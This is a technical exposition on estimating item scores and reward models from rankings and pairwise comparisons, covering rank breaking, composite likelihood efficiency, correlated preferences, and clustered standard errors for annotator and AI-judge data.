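If the analyst uses all the pairs with equal weight, every factor of the composite likelihood is a correct probability, so the gradient of the composite log-likelihood has mean zero at the true item scores. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* also proves that no other item scores fit equally well on average if the rankings connect all the items.

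Using only adjacent pairs biases the estimate, even though A > B and B > C are enough to reconstruct the ranking A > B > C. A stands immediately above B in 47.6% of rankings and immediately below B in 27.6%, a ratio of 1.72 instead of 2.

The bias arises because the ranking itself determines which items are adjacent. If the annotator picks A first, A's win over B counts only if B then beats C, which has probability 2/3. If the annotator picks B first, B's win over A counts only if A then beats C, which has probability 4/5. The analyst therefore discards a larger share of A's wins than of B's.

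Keeping only the best and worst items from each ranking has the opposite effect. A is first and C last in 38.1% of rankings, and the reverse happens in 4.8%, so A appears to be eight times as strong as C instead of four times. With unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry fit to each set of pairs would give these weights:

| Pairs taken from each ranking | Fitted weights of A, B and C |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 4, 2, 1 |
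| The best item with each of the others | 4, 2, 1 |
| Adjacent items | 2.9, 1.8, 1 |
| The best item with the worst | 8, 2.4, 1 |

Comparing the best item with each of the others also selects pairs by their outcome, but this does not distort the odds within a pair. The annotator picks A first with probability 4/7 and B first with probability 2/7, and the analyst keeps the pair in both cases, so the ratio is still 2. The same argument applies at every later step.

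Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues proved in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that adjacent pairs give the right answer only if all items are equally strong. Their estimator solves a set of linear equations instead of maximizing a likelihood. Zhao and Xia found exactly when composite likelihood gives the right answer under the Plackett-Luce model. For each place in the ranking that the analyst uses, they must compare the item there with all the items below it and weight those comparisons equally. The weight can differ between places and can be zero for some.

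Community Alignment's best-of-four choices fit this rule, but if the four responses are equally good, each choice carries only 39% as much information as a complete ranking.

### Partial rankings

Annotators sometimes reveal only part of a ranking. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, give an example with six items in which a beats b and d, b beats c, both c and d beat e, and e beats f. The full likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of all complete rankings consistent with these comparisons, which can be slow to compute. If an annotator names only the item in place p and the unordered set of items above it, the sum has (p − 1)! terms, or about 3.6 million for p = 11.

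Splitting avoids the sum, but using every pair is no longer safe. The facts in the example imply 13 pairs, and only six satisfy the rule for consistency: a's wins over the other five items and e's win over f. The analyst can't use b's win over c, because the data do not show whether b also ranks above d.

Khetan and Oh use the term "separator" for an item, such as a or e, when every other item is known to be above or below it. They recommend dividing the weight of a separator's comparisons by the number of items below it, so that each separator has the same total weight. Their bound on the error depends on the number of separators, not the number of pairs. For example, picking the best of 100 items yields 99 pairs but only one separator.

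The weights matter most when people choose from sets of different sizes. In one simulation, 1,024 people ranked their top eight out of 128 items, and about 82,000 others chose the better of two. Weighting all pairs equally gave a mean squared error about ten times that of the recommended weights, because the top-eight rankings produced so many dependent pairs that they outweighed the two-item comparisons.

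Even good weights cannot make up for missing comparisons. When the simulated people ranked only the worst eight of 128 items, about 200 of the 1,024 items in the study never appeared in a usable pair because they were too good to be ranked among anyone's worst eight.

Khetan and Oh compare their error bound with a lower bound for unbiased estimators in the case where people name only the item in place p. Ignoring logarithmic factors, splitting increases the squared error by at most a factor of order p, but it avoids summing over (p − 1)! orderings.

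### Other kinds of noise

The Plackett-Luce model is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel-distributed noise to each item's score and sorting the results. Gumbel noise is skewed, while the normal noise in Thurstone's model is symmetric, and this difference changes which pairs are safe to use.

*Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) gives a general condition under which using all pairs is the only consistent choice. Zhao and Xia proved that when the noise is independent and has the same symmetric distribution for every item, as normal noise can, a composite likelihood is consistent only if it weights every pair of places in the ranking equally. The analyst can still weight some pairs of items more heavily, as long as the weights do not depend on which item won and the weighted pairs connect all the items.

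A best-of-four choice is therefore a riskier source of pairs than a complete ranking. Its three pairs give the right answer under the Plackett-Luce model but not under normal noise, even with the correct normal formula for each pair. When the analyst uses all pairs from complete rankings, only the probabilities of single comparisons have to be right.

Giving more weight to pairs of items with similar scores can improve precision. Zhao and Xia tested this in simulations with ten items and Plackett-Luce rankings, estimating the scores first and then using them to set the weights. Their estimates were more precise than those from Khetan and Oh's weights alone. Two rounds of an algorithm that fits the Plackett-Luce model directly were more precise still, but took longer.

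### The cost when items are equally good

Suppose m items are equally good and the analyst uses all pairs. The slope of the composite log-likelihood with respect to an item's score is its number of wins minus the expected number. An item in place r beats m − r others, and the expected number is (m − 1)/2, so the slope is

(m + 1)/2 − r.

Every place from 1 to m is equally likely, so the variance of the slope is J = (m² − 1)/12. The item takes part in m − 1 comparisons, each with curvature 1/4, which gives H = (m − 1)/4. These are the entries for a single item, but by symmetry the complete matrices are in the same proportion. Therefore

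J/H = (m + 1)/3,

H²/J = 3(m − 1) / (4(m + 1)).

For the full likelihood, consider the step at which s items remain. A given item is still among them with probability s/m, and the annotator then picks it with probability 1/s. This step contributes

(s/m) × (1/s) × (1 − 1/s) = (1 − 1/s)/m

to the information. Adding up the steps from s = m down to s = 2 gives 1 − h/m, where h = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The relative efficiency of splitting is

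[3(m − 1) / (4(m + 1))] / (1 − h/m).

| Items ranked | Pairs | Independent comparisons with the same precision | Relative efficiency | True variance divided by reported variance | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 96% | 1.33 | 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 94% | 1.67 | 87% |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 88% | 3.33 | 72% |
| 20 | 190 | 27.1 | 83% | 7 | 54% |

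The efficiency tends to 75% as rankings grow longer. The loss is modest because a ranking contains much less information than its number of pairs suggests. A ranking of nine items yields 36 pairs, but even with the full likelihood it provides only as much information as 12.3 independent comparisons. Confidence intervals that treat the pairs as independent are a much bigger problem than the lost precision, and they get worse as rankings get longer.

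These figures assume equal strengths but are a reasonable guide when strengths differ moderately. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the efficiency is 99% for the difference between A and B, 96% for A and C, and 93% for B and C. The true variance is between 1.19 and 1.39 times the reported variance, compared with 1.33 times for three equal items.

### Where the lost precision goes

For four equally good items, it is easy to compare the composite score with the full score:

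| Place | Slope from all pairs | Slope from the full likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.08 |
| Fourth | −1.5 | −1.08 |

The relative efficiency equals the squared correlation between the columns, which is 0.94. Splitting gives every step down the ranking equal weight, whereas the full likelihood gives the step from third to fourth place three times the weight of the step from first to second, because under the Plackett-Luce model the annotator has passed over the last item at every choice.

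An analyst can reproduce the full score by dividing each comparison's weight by the number of items that remained when the annotator picked the winner. In a ranking of four, the first item's wins get a weight of 1/4, the second item's wins 1/3 and the third item's win 1/2. When the items are equally good, this removes the loss of efficiency. Khetan and Oh's weights, which are 1/3, 1/2 and 1 for the same ranking, are 97% efficient for both four and nine items. This helps explain why their estimates were as precise as full maximum likelihood in simulations where people ranked their top choices.

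But someone who trusts the Plackett-Luce model enough to use such weights might as well maximize the full likelihood, which is no harder to compute for complete rankings. Equal weights make more sense for someone who trusts only the probabilities of single comparisons.

Rankings of different lengths call for different weights even if the analyst weights all pairs within a ranking equally. The best weight per pair is then proportional to H/J, and so to 1/(m + 1). By this rule, a ranking of nine should have three times the total weight of a ranking of four. If half the rankings have four equally good items and half have nine, the efficiencies relative to the full likelihood are:

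| Weighting | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|
| Every ranking equally, as in InstructGPT's loss | 67% |
| Every pair equally | 84% |
| Every pair by 1/(m + 1) | 89% |

For data like these, InstructGPT's weights lose much more precision than splitting itself does.

### Many items and unequal strengths

*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* also gives a variance formula for many items of unequal strength, each of which appears in only some of the rankings. Its analysis starts from the equations that define the estimate. For each item, the number of wins in a ranking depends only on its place, so setting the slope to zero amounts to requiring that

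average observed place = average expected place,

where the averages run over all the rankings that include the item. The expected place depends only on the Bradley-Terry probabilities of beating each opponent. The estimate therefore matches average places and does not need a correct model of the dependence between pairs.

The full likelihood leads to a different equation. At each step up to and including the one where the annotator picks a given item, the model gives a probability that this item will be the next pick. The sum of these probabilities must average 1 over the rankings.

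The variance does depend on how the pairs are related. For item k, let p_j be the probability that k beats opponent j, and let q_jt be the probability that k beats both j and t. Define

D = Σ p_j(1 − p_j), summed over all of k's opponents in all its rankings,

C = 2 Σ (q_jt − p_j p_t), summed over all pairs of opponents within each ranking.

The variance of item k's estimated score is then approximately

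(D + C)/D².

If the comparisons were independent, C would be zero and the formula would give the usual 1/D. Under the Plackett-Luce model, q_jt = w_k/(w_k + w_j + w_t), which is always greater than p_j p_t, so an item that beat one opponent is more likely to have beaten the other. C is therefore positive, and the usual standard error of an item score is too small whatever the strengths. With equal strengths, each difference q_jt − p_j p_t is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the ratio (D + C)/D is again (m + 1)/3.

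### When the formula holds

The formula treats the opponents' scores as known, so it needs conditions on which items appear together. Besides some balance in how often items appear, the general theorem for rankings with a fixed schedule has these conditions:

- The item scores and the number of items per ranking stay bounded as the number of items grows.
- The rankings connect every group of items well to the rest, so that errors cannot build up along a chain of weak links.
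- No two items share a large fraction of their rankings, since their estimates would then be strongly correlated.

Ordinary paired comparisons have no equivalent of the last condition if each pair is compared only once. The condition fails if annotators always rank the same four systems. The analyst should then use the full matrices H and J instead of a separate formula for each item.

In one simulation, intervals became unreliable when some items appeared far more often than others. There were 300 items, including a small group of 30, and the intervals initially covered the true scores about 95% of the time. Adding more and more rankings within the small group sharply reduced coverage for its members. The extra rankings lowered the reported standard errors but added little information about how the group compared with the other 270 items. Full maximum likelihood had the same problem, so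 splitting the rankings into pairs did not cause it.

### Computing time and precision in simulations

Since the variance formula uses at most three items at a time, computing it takes on the order of M(M − 1) operations per ranking of M items. The corresponding formula for the full likelihood averages over all possible rankings, which takes on the order of M! operations. For M = 8, M! is 720 times M(M − 1). For M = 14, M(M − 1) is 182 and M! is about 87 billion.

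This overstates the advantage of splitting. The factorial comes from averaging the curvature over all permutations to get its expected value. An analyst who trusts the Plackett-Luce model can use the curvature at the observed rankings instead.

The main simulation had 200 items with scores between −0.5 and 0.5 and about 5,800 rankings of three to six items. Over 300 repetitions, the methods gave these results:

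| Method | Average standard error | Coverage | Seconds to compute standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, with the formula above | 0.131 | 95.0% | 0.93 |
| Full likelihood | 0.124 | 95.0% | 47.7 |
| Likelihood of the top two places | 0.159 | 95.0% | 1.84 |
| Likelihood of the first place only | 0.220 | 95.1% | 0.64 |

The ratio of the first two variances is 0.90. The formulas for H, J and the full information also predict 0.90 for an equal mix of rankings of three to six equally good items. Using only the winner of each ranking increased the variance far more than splitting did, to about three times that of the full likelihood.

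The same paper applies the method to 6,328 horse races in Hong Kong, most of them with 12 or 14 runners. The top-rated of the 2,814 horses had an average place of 1.81 in 21 races and an estimated score of 5.66, with a 95% interval from 4.81 to 6.50. The second-rated horse had a better average place, 1.36, but in only 11 races, and its interval was wider, from 3.32 to 7.52. In a race between 14 equally good horses, standard errors that ignored the dependence would have been less than half the correct size.

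### Rewards that are weighted sums of features

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes rankings for a reward that is a weighted sum of d fixed features. Annotators' rankings of K responses to each prompt follow the Plackett-Luce model, and the developer either maximizes the full likelihood or splits each ranking into all its pairs.

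Both estimates converge to the true weights and are approximately normal, and the full likelihood is at least as precise in large samples.

When the responses are equally good, the figures for item scores also apply to feature weights. The composite score for the weights is the sum, over the ranking, of each response's feature vector times its slope, (K + 1)/2 − r. The covariance matrix of this sum is (K + 1)/3 times its sensitivity matrix, whatever the features are. The true variance of each weight is therefore 1.67 times the reported variance when K = 4 and 3.33 times when K = 9, and efficiency is again 94% and 88%, respectively.

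Zhu and colleagues also prove bounds for finite samples. They measure the error by the root mean square error of the estimated reward differences over the pairs in the training data. For splitting, with probability at least 1 − δ, this error is at most of order

√((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of rankings, not the number of pairs. The constant depends on how large the rewards can be. The bound for the full likelihood is worse by a factor of at least K², or 81 for rankings of nine, even though the full likelihood is more precise in large samples. Zhu and colleagues put this down to a loose proof, so a developer should not use these bounds to choose between the two methods.

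Their experiment compared the methods on artificial data, using 10 to 500 rankings with K = 4 or K = 9. They drew the features and true weights at random from a three-dimensional normal distribution. Both errors shrank as the number of rankings grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for K = 9.

The equal-strength formula predicts the same pattern, with splitting making typical errors about 3% larger for K = 4 and 7% larger for K = 9. These percentages are only a rough guide to the experiment, because its rewards were far from equal. The rewards of two responses typically differed by about 2.4, which gives the better response a 92% chance of winning.

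## Can comparison data reveal the dependence itself?

Rank breaking and the independence likelihood estimate how good items are on average, but not which preferences go together in the same person. Learning that requires fitting a model of the dependence, which some comparison data cannot support.

### When correlated preferences matter

Suppose A, B and C each win half of their comparisons against each other, but B and C are so similar that people who like one usually like the other. The Plackett-Luce model predicts that each is the first choice of a third of the population. Suppose instead that preferences come from normally distributed utilities with equal means and variances, a correlation of 0.8 between B and C, and no correlation with A. Then A is the first choice of 43% of people, and B and C of only 29% each, because B and C appeal to the same people. The Plackett-Luce model cannot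 produce these shares when the pairwise results are even, because it assumes that the odds between two options never depend on which other options are available (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Correlation also helps predict one person's choices. In this example, half of all people prefer C to A, compared with 86% of those who prefer B to A.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a survey in which people ranked kinds of sushi. For a menu of two kinds, a model without correlation gives fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. A model with correlation replaces the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who care less for tuna. More people in the test data found their favorite on the second menu.

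### Thurstone's model in two dimensions

In Thurstone's model, a judge's choice between two items depends on the difference between the judge's utilities for them, plus noise specific to that pair. Write μᵢ for the mean utility of item i across judges, σᵢⱼ for the covariances and ω² for the variance of the noise. Without this noise, every judge's answers would follow a ranking. With it, a judge can give circular answers. The probability that i beats j is

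Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢᵢ + σⱼⱼ − 2σᵢⱼ + ω²)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. If the same judge also compares k with l, the two utility differences have covariance

σᵢₖ − σᵢₗ − σⱼₖ + σⱼₗ.

The analyst can use this covariance to compute the two-dimensional normal probabilities that make up the pairwise likelihood. Judges are the independent clusters, so the sandwich variance applies.

Cattelan used simulations to compare this method with full maximum likelihood and with limited information estimation, which psychologists often use. Limited information estimation converts the observed shares of single answers and of pairs of answers into thresholds and correlations of normal variables, then finds the model parameters that most closely match those thresholds and correlations.

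In the first setting, 100 judges compared four items whose utilities had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the three methods performed almost identically. For every parameter, the standard deviations of their estimates were within 0.01 of each other. These standard deviations ranged from 0.13 to 0.15 for the means and from 0.14 to 0.20 for the correlations. Nominal 95% intervals from the pairwise likelihood covered the true means 93.0% to 96.4% of the time and the true correlations 93.3% to 98.5% of the time.

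The second setting, again with 100 judges, is harder because the variances are unknown too. It measures three items relative to a fourth and also lets a judge's view of an item change with its opponent. The methods now differ:

| Parameter (true value) | SD, full likelihood | SD, limited information | SD, pairwise likelihood | Coverage of pairwise 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, item 1 (−0.2) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 93.5% |
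| Mean, item 2 (1) | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 96.0% |
| Mean, item 3 (−1.5) | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 93.8% |
| Variance, item 1 (1.5) | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.95 | 92.2% |
| Variance, item 2 (4) | 1.75 | 4.48 | 2.15 | 92.4% |
| Variance, item 3 (3) | 1.42 | 3.25 | 1.73 | 93.7% |

Pairwise likelihood had a relative efficiency of 84% to 90% for the means, but only 66% to 73% for the variances, based on the squared ratios of standard deviations. A few very large estimates also raised its averages. For item 2, whose true variance was 4, the average estimate was 4.45 and the median 3.92. This skewness probably explains why the intervals for variances and covariances contained the true values too rarely, and Cattelan suggests replacing them with bootstrap intervals or intervals based on the pairwise likelihood function. Full maximum likelihood was the most precise method, but its optimization sometimes stopped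 at a point that was not a proper maximum.

### Six universities

For the 303 Vienna students who compared six universities, the pairwise likelihood gives a correlation of 0.72 between the utilities of Barcelona and Milan, with a standard error of 0.06. The correlation between Paris and St. Gallen is −0.50, with a standard error of 0.16.

Allowing for correlation hardly changes the average ranking. London leads Stockholm by 1.08 standard deviations of the difference, compared with 1.00 in a model that treats all the comparisons as independent. Barcelona's lead is 0.33 in both models. Predictions for individual students change much more. The model with correlation predicts that 49% of all students lean toward Milan over St. Gallen, but that about 80% of those who lean toward Barcelona over St. Gallen do.

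The correlations are less certain than their standard errors suggest. Cattelan presents a second set of estimates that fits the data exactly as well, in which the correlation between Paris and St. Gallen is −0.69 instead of −0.50, and the one between Barcelona and London is −0.06 instead of 0.06. Data from more students would not help to decide between the two sets.

Choices depend only on differences between utilities. If a judge likes every item a little more, no answer changes, so an analyst cannot estimate from the data how much judges vary in their overall enthusiasm. Multiplying all the means, utilities and noise by the same factor changes no answer either. Whether the utilities are independent is also partly a matter of convention. For three items, independent utilities with variance 1 give the same probabilities as correlated utilities with variances 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25. The analyst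 has to impose n + 2 constraints for n items, one of which sets the zero point of the means.

Statements about differences do not depend on these conventions. In both sets of estimates, the students' utility difference between Paris and St. Gallen has 5.4 times the variance of the difference between Barcelona and Milan. Both sets also give the same predictions for individual students.

### Why isolated comparisons are not enough

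Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a result that seems to rule out even this much. They use normal utilities without pair noise. To remove the ambiguities just described, they adopt the convention that each person's utilities sum to zero and the variances sum to the number of items, and they assume the utilities have no other exact linear relationship. With three or more items, every choice of means and covariances then has infinitely many alternatives that give exactly the same win probability for every pair.

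Counting parameters makes this plausible. With three items, the model has two differences in means and three variances and covariances of differences. Fixing the arbitrary scale removes one, leaving four free parameters. There are only three pairwise win probabilities to determine them. With n items, the model has n − 2 more free parameters than there are win probabilities.

If all the means are equal, every win probability is 1/2 whatever the correlations are. If the means differ, each win probability depends only on the ratio of the mean difference to the standard deviation of that difference. A 69% win rate could come from a mean difference of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, or from a stronger average preference with more disagreement, such as a mean difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 2.

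The university correlations could be estimated from pairwise comparisons because each student made up to 15 comparisons and the data record which answers came from the same student. The impossibility result covers only the separate win probabilities, which are all an analyst can learn if every comparison comes from a different person or the dataset omits annotator identities. In the example with A, B and C, half of all people prefer A to B and half prefer A to C, whatever the correlation between B and C. But the share who prefer A in both comparisons is 43% if that correlation is 0.8 and 33% if it is zero. An analyst can see this difference only by linking two answers from the same person.

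Recording identities helps only if the fitting method uses them, as pairwise likelihood does and independence likelihood does not.

### Asking about three items at once

A single question can also provide joint information if it offers three items. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues propose asking people for the best of three. They use the identity

P(A > B > C) = P(B > C) − P(B is the best of the three),

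which holds because someone who prefers B to C ranks either B first or A first. Best-of-three and pairwise choices together therefore determine the probabilities of all six rankings. Best-of-three choices among only three items would not be enough on their own, since they give two independent shares for four parameters.

The proof that the six probabilities determine the model has these steps:

1. Each pairwise win probability gives the mean difference in units of its standard deviation.
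2. The joint probability of two comparisons rises with the correlation between their utility differences, so it determines that correlation.
3. The difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. The correlations therefore fix the relative standard deviations, just as the angles of a triangle fix the relative lengths of its sides.
4. Two sets of three items that share a pair must agree on that pair's variance, which puts all the sets on one scale.

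The corresponding estimator runs in polynomial time and uses only about n² of the possible sets of three items, whose number grows like n³. Estimating every mean and covariance to within ε takes on the order of n²/ε² rankings, multiplied by logarithmic factors and by 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three items. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on n²/ε² in general. The factor of 1/γ²⁴ makes the guarantee useless for planning a survey, because three items have six possible rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸.

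The experiments instead fit the models by maximum likelihood. They test whether a model can predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. These are median accuracies:

| Data | Model without correlation | Correlated model, fitted to pairs | Correlated model, fitted to best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal means, covariances of ±1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
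| Simulated, equal means, random covariances | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Simulated, unequal means, random covariances | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Sushi, everyone ranks every kind | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Netflix, movies with over 150,000 ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |

The third row shows that pairs can carry some information about correlation when the means differ, although they do not determine it. On real data, modeling correlation helped little. Across 16 combinations of datasets and settings, the best-of-three model matched the model without correlation in 14, beat it by two points in one and trailed it by one point in the other. The correlated model fitted to pairs was worse than the model without correlation in all 16. It is therefore riskier to estimate correlations from data that cannot determine them than to leave them out.

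### Asking the same person twice

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies the simplest case, a single pair of responses. If annotators split evenly, they may all be choosing at random, or half may always prefer A and half B. Anonymous labels look the same in both cases. If each annotator labels the pair twice, those who choose at random contradict themselves half the time, while those with firm preferences never do.

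To measure this, code a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and let τ be the variance across annotators of their average answer. If the two answers are independent given the annotator's taste, then

τ = 2 × (D_different − D_same),

where D_different is the rate at which two different annotators disagree and D_same is the rate at which an annotator's two answers disagree. With a 70–30 split, different annotators disagree 42% of the time. If annotators contradict themselves 15% of the time, τ is 0.54. Without repeats, τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84.

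People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make τ too large. Repeats also cannot distinguish indifference from other random variation, because an annotator with no preference who must choose may pick either response each time. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "no preference" option reveals how common such cases are. The method needs many annotators per question. With plentiful single labels, the standard error of τ from m repeated pairs is at most about 1/√m, so a standard error of 0.05 can take 400 annotators.

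Linked answers also help to estimate average rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons do not determine the average reward across types of users, and shows that an approximate correction is possible if each comparison comes with another by the same user. A 69% win rate, for example, could come from a shared reward difference of 0.80, or from a difference of 2 for half of the annotators and none for the rest. If each annotator answered twice independently, the correlation between the two answers across annotators would be zero in the first case and 0.17 in the second. With about 140 annotators, a correlation of 0.17 would be twice its standard error.

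Another approach is to ask about responses one at a time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a normally distributed reward and proves that pairwise preferences alone do not determine its mean and standard deviation. The probabilities that the reward exceeds two fixed levels are enough to determine both. For example, if the reward exceeds 0 with probability 84% and 1 with probability 50%, its mean and standard deviation are both about 1. These answers show how much opinions of a response vary, but linked answers are still needed to show which opinions tend to occur together.

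### From items to features

Responses in reward-model data rarely recur, so a covariance for every pair of responses would be of little use. A developer can instead let each annotator have their own feature weights, with covariance matrix V across annotators. If the same annotator makes two comparisons with feature differences x and x′, the reward differences have covariance xᵀVx′, even if the prompts are unrelated. The developer can estimate V with a pairwise likelihood, using annotators who each judged several prompts. With 4,096 features, V has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so estimating it is realistic only for a few features, such as length and formality.

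In this model, single comparisons also contain some information about V, because disagreement between annotators pulls win rates toward 50% by an amount that depends on the features. But that information depends on the exact shape of the assumed distribution, and linked answers are more direct evidence.

Comparisons that share a response need a different random effect. For contests between animals, Cattelan describes a model in which an animal's strength is a weighted sum of its observed traits plus an unobserved part with variance σ². If each contest also has noise with variance 1, two contests that share an animal have a latent correlation of σ²/(1 + 2σ²) when both are scored from that animal's side. The contests in a single tournament may all be connected. When Cattelan wrote, simulations of pairwise likelihood were encouraging, but there was no large-sample theory for a growing number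 of animals. Reward-model data are easier because responses to different prompts are never compared. If annotator effects are negligible, each prompt with at least three responses therefore provides a separate small tournament from which to estimate σ².

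## How should uncertainty be computed when comparisons share prompts, annotators or responses?

An analyst can compute valid error bars without modeling the dependence, knowing only which comparisons may depend on each other. The residuals of the fitted model show how strong the dependence is. In the simplest case, one-way clustering, comparisons on the same prompt may depend on each other in any way, while comparisons on different prompts are independent.

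### Clustering by prompt

For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the procedure has six steps:

1. Fit the weights θ by maximizing the independence likelihood, as usual.
2. For each comparison, compute the score (y − p)x from the outcome y, the fitted win probability p and the feature difference x.
3. Add up the scores within each prompt g to get S_g.
4. Estimate J by adding S_g S_gᵀ over all G prompts and multiplying by G/(G − 1). Estimate H by adding p(1 − p)xxᵀ over all comparisons.
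5. Compute the sandwich variance V = H⁻¹JH⁻¹. Here H and J are totals for the whole dataset, so no further division by the number of prompts is necessary.
6. For a reward difference d = c·θ, take the interval d ± 1.96√(cᵀVc) and apply σ to both ends. This gives an interval for the win probability that always stays between 0 and 1.

Step 3 accounts for the dependence. In the earlier example of 200 prompts with five annotators each, the first system wins 60% of the judgments. If all five annotators choose the first system on a prompt, the summed score is 5 − 3 = 2 (five wins minus the three expected), which adds 4 to J. Squaring the five scores separately would add only 0.8. A prompt with three wins and two losses adds 0 to J, whereas squaring its scores separately would add 1.2. Positive dependence makes lopsided prompts more common, which increases J. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.3,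 the interval for the win probability runs from 55.4% to 64.4%. Assuming independence would give 56.9% to 63.0%.

If the model multiplies parameters together, H needs an additional term that contains the residuals. OSCAR, the ranking model of Liu and colleagues, requires this term because it multiplies each score difference by the AI judge's sensitivity to quality.

### Resampling whole prompts

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated fitting. The analyst draws G prompts at random with replacement, keeps every comparison on each drawn prompt, and refits the model. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. The bootstrap also works for quantities with no convenient variance formula. Liu and colleagues used it to test how well scores from AI judges predict human votes on MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts. They drew the same prompts for the AI verdicts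 and the human votes, which preserved the dependence between the two.

Resampling individual comparisons instead of prompts breaks up the clusters. In the example above, it would give the standard error of 0.065 that assumes independence, not the correct 0.096.

Both methods become unreliable with few clusters. The estimate of J is a sum of G terms, and because the cluster scores sum to zero at the fitted weights, its rank is at most G − 1. With 115 annotators as clusters and 4,096 weights, at least 3,982 independent combinations of weights would get a standard error of zero. Liu and colleagues therefore require more prompts than parameters. MT-Bench only just meets this requirement, because six candidate models and 20 judges already need 64 parameters before the model includes any preference judges have for their own model family.

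With few parameters and few clusters, it helps to replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t distribution, which is 2.26 for ten clusters. The bootstrap can also fail in small datasets, because a resample may omit all of an item's wins or split the items into groups with no comparisons between them. An unpenalized Bradley-Terry fit then has no finite estimate.

One dominant cluster can be worse than a few equal ones. Suppose one prompt supplies half of all judgments and the noise from the other prompts is negligible. If that prompt's win rate is off by a, the estimate is off by a/2. The prompt's residual is also only a/2, because the fit has moved halfway toward the prompt's win rate. The prompt has half the weight, so the reported standard error is a/4. The estimate is therefore always two reported standard errors from the truth, and a 95% interval always misses because it extends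 only 1.96 standard errors. Under the bootstrap, 37% of resamples leave the dominant prompt out and 26% include it more than once, so the estimates fall into separate clumps, a sign that the normal approximation has failed.

### A simulation with five judges

Liu and colleagues tested prompt clustering on simulated data with known answers. Eight candidate models have equally spaced scores from −0.85 to 0.85. On each prompt, five judges see the same two responses in the same order, so 1,000 to 10,000 judgments correspond to 200 to 2,000 prompts. The judges differ in sensitivity, and each has biases toward one display position, toward longer responses, and for or against its own model family. The more verbose response appears first on 85% of prompts.

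Shared normal noise creates a latent correlation of 0.6 between judgments on the same prompt. For two judgments at even odds, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.41 between the verdicts. The noise does not change any individual win probability, so the independence likelihood is still correct if the model includes the biases.

The target is the probability that an unbiased judge of average sensitivity prefers one candidate to another. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained this probability, averaged over all 28 pairs of candidates and 100 replications. The last three rows use 2,500 judgments.

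| Simulated data | OSCAR, clustered by prompt | OSCAR, assuming independence | Model without bias terms, clustered by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and dependence, 1,000 to 10,000 judgments | 94.4–95.2% | 82.8–84.1% | 55.3%, falling to 36.3% |
| Dependence only | 96.3% | 83.6% | 95.6% |
| Bias only | 95.4% | 95.0% | 38.1% |
| Neither | 93.9% | 93.9% | 93.6% |

Coverage of about 83% means that the variance computed under independence is roughly half the true variance. Clustering corrects the variance, but it cannot correct an interval centered on the wrong value. The third model's coverage falls with more data because its intervals narrow without moving toward the true value. At 10,000 judgments, its typical error in a win probability is 11.6 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for OSCAR.

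The theorem behind the clustered intervals requires independent prompts with a bounded number of judgments each, fixed sets of candidates and judges, and a correct model of each individual verdict. The simulation meets these conditions and shows that the approximation is already accurate at 200 prompts, but it does not test whether the approximation remains accurate when the model is wrong.

### How position bias shrinks a judge's apparent sensitivity

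Showing every pair in both orders cancels the advantage of the first position, but Liu and colleagues show that a model without a position term still underestimates how well the judge can tell good responses from bad ones.

Suppose a response is better than its rival by x, and the judge's sensitivity is γ. The log-odds that the judge chooses it are γx + β if it appears first and γx − β if it appears second. With both orders equally common, its average chance of winning is

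m(x) = ½[σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)].

At x = 0 this equals 1/2, as it would for an unbiased judge. But the slope is different. Since the slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), the slope of m at x = 0 is γσ(β)[1 − σ(β)]. Write D for the judge's chance of choosing the first of two equally good responses minus the chance of choosing the second. Then σ(β) = (1 + D)/2, and the slope becomes γ(1 − D²)/4. A model with no position term and sensitivity γ′ has slope γ′/4 at the same point, so the fitted sensitivity is approximately

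γ′ = γ(1 − D²).

A judge who chooses the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has D = 0.8, and the fitted sensitivity is only 36% of the true one. The formula is accurate when the responses are close in quality. For larger differences, the fitted sensitivity still lies between zero and the true value. Unbalanced orders can reduce it further. With γ = β = 1, the fitted sensitivity is about 0.79 when orders are balanced, but 0.53 in Liu and colleagues' example, where the better response appears first only 40% of the time.

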